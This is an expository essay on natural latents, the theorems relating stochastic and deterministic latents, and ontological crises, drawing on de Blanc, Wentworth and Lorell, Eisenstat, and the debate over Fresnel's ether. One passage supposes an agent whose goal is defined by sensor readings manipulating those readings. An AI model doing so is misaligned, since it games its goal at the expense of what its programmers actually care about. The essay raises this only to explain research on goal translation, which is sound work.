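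In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one, which meets a stricter definition, exists with an error of roughly ε. They offered $500 for a proof and would have accepted an error larger by a factor of two or three. On 22 August they announced their own proof, with a factor of 9, and closed the bounty.

Their proof began by replacing the latent with a new one drawn at random using only one of the observables. The new latent satisfies one of the looser redundancy conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell had published a lemma a day earlier, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, that was supposed to show that the other redundancy error grows only by a small factor. The rest of the proof improved the new latent as far as possible and then merged the values that had become interchangeable.

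The lemma was false. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but when it closed they studied the winning proof instead. They found the error after about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The lemma's proof scaled two sets of probabilities down towards zero and then used an approximation that is accurate only if their ratio is close to 1, but scaling both down at the same rate doesn't change their ratio. Gillen and Harwood also found a counterexample to the lemma, which Lorell helped strengthen until the error grew without limit. Lorell and Wentworth had seen similar cases in their own tests and had attributed them to rounding errors.

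The translation theorem was unaffected, because it already used the stricter definition. In October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the lemma that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, but this did not settle the original conjecture. Gillen and Harwood searched for counterexamples to that conjecture and found none. In their searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In January 2026 they wrote that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within "the next year or two".

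It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, after about a month of experiments with AI models. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function Γ of the pair such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)],

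with C = 1771. Another researcher had already written out the conjecture in Lean independently, and the proof works for that version too. Lorell called it unsuitable for "even impolite human company" and made no attempt to present it in prose.

The inequality compares sums of errors, and this turns out to matter. One reader wanted a cleaner result, in which Γ mediates at least as well as Λ and only the redundancy errors may grow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample. Take two fair bits that agree 90% of the time, and a latent that reveals the first bit on 1% of occasions and is otherwise blank:

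| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit revealed 1% of the time | 0.526 | 0.005 | 0.530 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| The first bit itself | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The constant mediates slightly worse than the first latent, so the cleaner version rules it out. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469, a hundred times those of the first latent. If the first latent revealed the bit one time in a million, the factor would be a million, so no fixed factor can work. The sum avoids this problem because it allows a tiny loss in mediation in exchange for a gain in redundancy.

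Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, soon reduced Lorell's constant to 698, and a later proof reduced it to 96. One contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, proved a bound for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. The smallest possible constant for two observables is at least 1.948, somewhat more than Gillen and Harwood's searches had suggested.

The gap between 1.948 and 96 matters a lot in practice. The errors of Carol's bias add up to about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. But a latent that never varies has an error of only 3.9 bits, the amount of information the two batches share. Each doubling of the batches adds only half a bit to that amount, so Carol would have to double them about 184 times before the theorem guaranteed anything better than the unvarying latent. If the true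 constant is close to 2, it would already guarantee her a latent with a total error of about 2 bits.

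## What survives when a theory or an AI changes its concepts

A model's *ontology* is the set of concepts, or latent variables, in which it describes the world. An *ontology shift* is a change from one set to another. Chemists went through one when they gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, and began to explain burning with oxygen. An AI system may go through one as it learns. The shift causes a problem if an agent's goal was stated in the old concepts, because the new ontology may contain nothing that corresponds to them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis.

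One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, and can no longer tell from its goal which states are better. The programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal by sensor readings, which both theories share. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world itself. Readings are only a proxy for it, and the agent might manipulate them.

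### Moving a goal between models

De Blanc's solution is to map each state of the new model to states of the old one and give it the value that the old goal gave those states. If U is the old goal and φ is the map, the new goal gives each new state s the value U(φ(s)), averaged by probability when φ maps s to several old states. He chooses φ together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. The new model's prediction of an action's effect should nearly match the result of translating the new state into the old model, predicting the effect there and translating back.

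He tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs of a search program was:

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

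The agent therefore goes to square 5, as it should. But this goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If its goal had been to stand on old square 3, the same map would give new square 4 a value of 1 and new square 3 a value of about 0.5, so the agent would stop on square 4, one step from the right end. A programmer who had meant "two steps from the left end" would have wanted new square 3. In the old corridor, "one step from the right end" and "two steps from the left end" describe the same square, so the old model doesn't determine which one the programmer meant.

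De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models.

His method also lacks the advance check that natural latents provide. That check can apply even to very different models. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, for example, Alice treats some numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that different minds often share concepts in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers looking inside neural networks have found concepts that people recognise.

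But the translation theorem applies only if both models make the same predictions, and de Blanc's two corridor models do not. An agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times will see the right end if the corridor has four squares, but not if it has five.

### When predictions differ slightly

Alice and Bob need to agree only about the observables that the theorem uses. Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about the orbit of Mercury, but this would not matter if they agreed exactly about falling apples. Their predictions about apples are very close but not identical, which may not be enough.

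Suppose an engineer sends 100,000 random bits down an old cable every day, and a colleague records the 100,000 bits that come out. In model P, the cable is dead and the output is random noise. In model Q, the cable delivers the day's message intact with probability 0.001 and otherwise produces noise. If P is true, Q's predictions are worse than P's by only log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.0014 bits a day. They would need almost two years of records to halve the odds on Q.

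Yet the models have very different latents. Q has a nearly natural one, "the message that got through", which is blank on days when none did. It contains about 100 bits on average, since a 100,000-bit message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. Someone who sees only the input, or only the output, is unsure only about whether the message got through, and that uncertainty is 0.011 bits. P needs no latent, so a constant is an exact natural latent for it, and nobody can recover Q's 100 bits from a constant.

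The two models are close only when P is true. If Q is true, P predicts worse by about 100 bits a day on average, because it gives an intact message almost no chance. One might therefore require the models to be close in both directions. This doesn't help, as a small change to P shows:

| | P: cable never works | P: cable works one day in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Q's extra cost if P is true, in bits | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
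| P's extra cost if Q is true, in bits | 100 | 0.012 |
| Error of a constant latent in P, in bits | 0 | 0.010 |
| Information in Q's latent, in bits | 100 | 100 |

Wentworth and Lorell described this kind of failure in June 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Their example is a channel for sending a million-bit message. One model treats the channel as working and the other treats it as broken, but each allows a chance of about 2⁻⁵⁰ that the other is right. When either model is true, the other predicts worse by about 50 bits, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. The 50-bit gap is small only relative to the message, whereas the gaps in the last column of the table are small in absolute terms.

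Some commenters doubted that concepts should survive every small change in belief. One pointed out that neuroscientists can be right to replace their whole picture of a system after reading a short paper that reports a decisive experiment. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep two models, each with its own concepts, and assign a probability to each model.

That suggestion points to a way to fix the cable example. We can require a latent to stay nearly natural whatever the probability that the cable works. "The message that got through" passes because neither of its redundancy errors exceeds one bit. A constant fails because it leaves about 50,000 shared bits unexplained if the cable works half the time. If both models must use latents that pass, P has to include the message too. Wentworth and Lorell considered adding a requirement like this. They also considered measuring the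 gap between predictions differently, or building the theory around a single true distribution. In July 2024 they proved a general bound, which they called "mediocre", for one way of constructing latents, but it weakens as the number of variables grows.

### Shared data instead of shared predictions

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* proposes another remedy, which replaces probabilities with the lengths of shortest programs, the basis of Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Two people have the same recorded strings x₁, …, xₙ and use the same programming language. Each divides their description of the strings into a part Λ shared by all the strings and a remainder φᵢ for each one, so that a fixed program can rebuild xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ.

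Λ satisfies mediation if Λ and all the remainders together are almost as short as any description of the whole dataset. It satisfies redundancy if, for every i, Λ and φᵢ together are almost as short as any description of xᵢ alone. If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits, and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for all the data. A short program can therefore turn Λ into Λ′.

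This removes the disagreement about the cable, because the input and output recorded on a given day either match or don't. If they match, both people must put the message in the shared part; otherwise, neither shared part can contain much. The theorem also avoids part of Steiner's objection about unpacking and refitting. The translating program receives only Λ, and a Λ that satisfies redundancy as well as mediation leaves out the private details needed to rebuild the data.

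A commenter on the 2025 paper objected that this still does not allow for disagreement, because both people must have exactly the same data. The objection is fair, but shared data is a reasonable assumption for Egan's law, which concerns how old and new theories fit the same past record. Other limits are more serious. No algorithm can find shortest programs in general, and the bound holds only up to a constant that may be large. One reviewer also noted that the post does not prove that any interesting strings satisfy its conditions.

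### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables, but many concepts apply to only some of them. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* allows a separate latent for each non-empty subset of the observables, so three observables can have up to seven latents. The latents whose subsets include a given observable must together be enough to reconstruct it.

The score of such a division for a chosen set of observables is the sum of the information in each latent that bears on at least one of them. If a latent's subset lies inside a larger one, only the information it adds to the larger subset's latent counts. The sum is never less than the joint entropy of the chosen observables. A good division comes close to this minimum for every choice of observables, so it must not store a fact twice or attach it to observables it doesn't concern.

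*Elementary Condensation* gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, again with equal chances. The table gives the score in bits for three divisions:

| Division | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
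| Topic stored for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the division that stores the topic for all three words is perfect. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect divisions of the same observables have matching bundles, where a subset's bundle is its latent together with the latents of all larger subsets that contain it. A subset's bundle in either division determines its bundle in the other. If the scores are only close to perfect, some information may have moved to neighbouring subsets, so his approximate theorem uses a somewhat larger collection of the other division's latents to recover a bundle. The error depends on the excess score and on any dependence that the larger latents leave unexplained.

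The agreement between two natural latents follows as a special case. Given a natural latent Λ, assign it to the full set of observables, assign each Xᵢ to itself, and leave the other latents empty. The score for any group B of observables is then

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) = H(Λ, X_B) = H(X_B),

where the sum runs over the observables in B. The first equality uses mediation and the second uses redundancy, so the division is perfect. A second natural latent Λ′ gives another perfect division. No subset is larger than the full set, so the bundles there contain only Λ and Λ′, and each must determine the other.

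For smaller subsets the match is weaker, because it covers bundles and not single latents. Suppose one person records each word's private bit as 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while another uses 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Both divisions are perfect, but one person's bit gives no information about the other's until the topic is known. Bob also needs more for condensation than for the translation theorem for natural latents. Under that theorem he can use any latent that mediates, but here he must have a well-organised division of his own. Both people must still start with the same observables and the same predictions about them.

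The theory defines a good division but gives no method for finding one, so *Elementary Condensation* used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models. In an artificial dataset with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity using features that are mostly switched off, achieved 86% of the possible improvement. It did worse than principal component analysis, an older statistical method, when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. These tests show that the score can distinguish between methods, but they did not check the prediction from Eisenstat's theorem that two good divisions of a real network's concepts will match.

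### Fresnel's equations and the ether

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether theories keep their concepts. A favourite case is the work of Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who in the 1820s treated light as vibrations in an elastic ether that filled space. From this he derived how much light a surface reflects. If light arrives at an angle *i* and bends to an angle *r*, the reflected fractions for the two polarisations are

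sin²(*i* − *r*) / sin²(*i* + *r*) and tan²(*i* − *r*) / tan²(*i* + *r*).

Fresnel's equations predict that ordinary glass reflects about 9.2% of one polarisation and 0.85% of the other when light hits it at 45 degrees. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism gives the same equations, but it describes light as changing electric and magnetic fields and doesn't use Fresnel's elastic ether.

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan cited the ether, phlogiston and other abandoned ideas to argue that a successful theory need not describe anything real. He also denied that new theories generally contain old ones as limiting cases. He argued that this would require the new theory to assign values to all the old theory's variables, including the unobservable ones, and later physics assigns no value to the stiffness of Fresnel's ether. John Worrall replied in 1989 that the structure expressed in Fresnel's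 equations survived, although Fresnel's account of what was vibrating did not. Worrall conceded that the case was unusually neat, since old equations more often reappear only as approximations.

Worrall's example gives less support to Egan's Theorem than it seems to. Fresnel's equations relate angles and brightnesses that people can measure, so any theory that keeps his correct predictions must reproduce the equations. The refractive index of glass is a better test of whether hidden structure survives. Physicists can estimate the index from how far the glass bends light or from how much light it reflects. Measurement errors in the two experiments should be independent once the index is fixed, which makes the index approximately a natural latent. The index survived in Maxwell's theory, which derives it from the electric and magnetic properties of the material.

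The density of the ether fails the same test. Fresnel assumed that density differed between materials while stiffness stayed the same. In the 1830s James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann assumed a constant density instead, and obtained the same equations for reflection. The measurements could not determine the density, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it in later theories. Using natural latents to draw Worrall's line puts it in roughly the right place here, though this relies on hindsight about which measurements to compare.

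### Goals and practical advice

In a November 2020 discussion of Wentworth's maximum entropy theorem, one commenter asked whether the proof implied that people should still worry about death and try to prevent suffering if many-worlds is true. Wentworth replied that if a goal and the possible actions are both defined in high-level terms, the best action in the high-level model should stay best in any more detailed model that reduces to it. The best action could change only where the old theory had predicted worse than the new one.

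The commenter objected that new theories almost always change some policies, and gave satellite design as an example. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level, and engineers have to correct for this. The example fits Wentworth's condition, since Newtonian physics doesn't predict the difference. The commenter preferred to use Egan's law as a warning that a theory is probably wrong if it seems to recommend paralysis or fanaticism, though one that changes a few policies may be fine. Wentworth largely agreed.

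Wentworth's argument requires the models to agree about the effects of actions, and models that agree about past records may still disagree about those effects. Suppose Anna and Ben's manager can pay to repair the railway line. In the railway model, the repair would reduce Anna's lateness from 26% of days to 10%. A rival model fits the same records with a different hidden cause, such as late meetings the night before, and in that model the repair would not reduce her lateness. Wentworth acknowledged that a proof would depend on how the models learn about interventions. He also set aside whether morally right actions stay right, and preferred to ask what people want the world to look like. But people state those wants in concepts too, which brings back de Blanc's problem.

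A comment on the 2025 paper described how natural latents might help with this problem. If a person and an AI agree in their predictions about some future observations, the person's concept is redundant across those observations, and the AI's latent mediates between them, then the AI could make the observations and the person could in principle work out the value of the concept from the AI's latent without seeing them. The same commenter pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine. For example, neither heart rate nor facial expression settles how much pain a patient is in, and collecting more readings helps only if they would eventually settle it. Wentworth added that an AI's predictions may drift away from the person's as it learns, and the theorem does not reliably hold when their predictions differ.

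When asked how the work might lead to safer AI, Wentworth warned that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. He and Lorell planned to work out the core of a theory of agency before putting it into practice.
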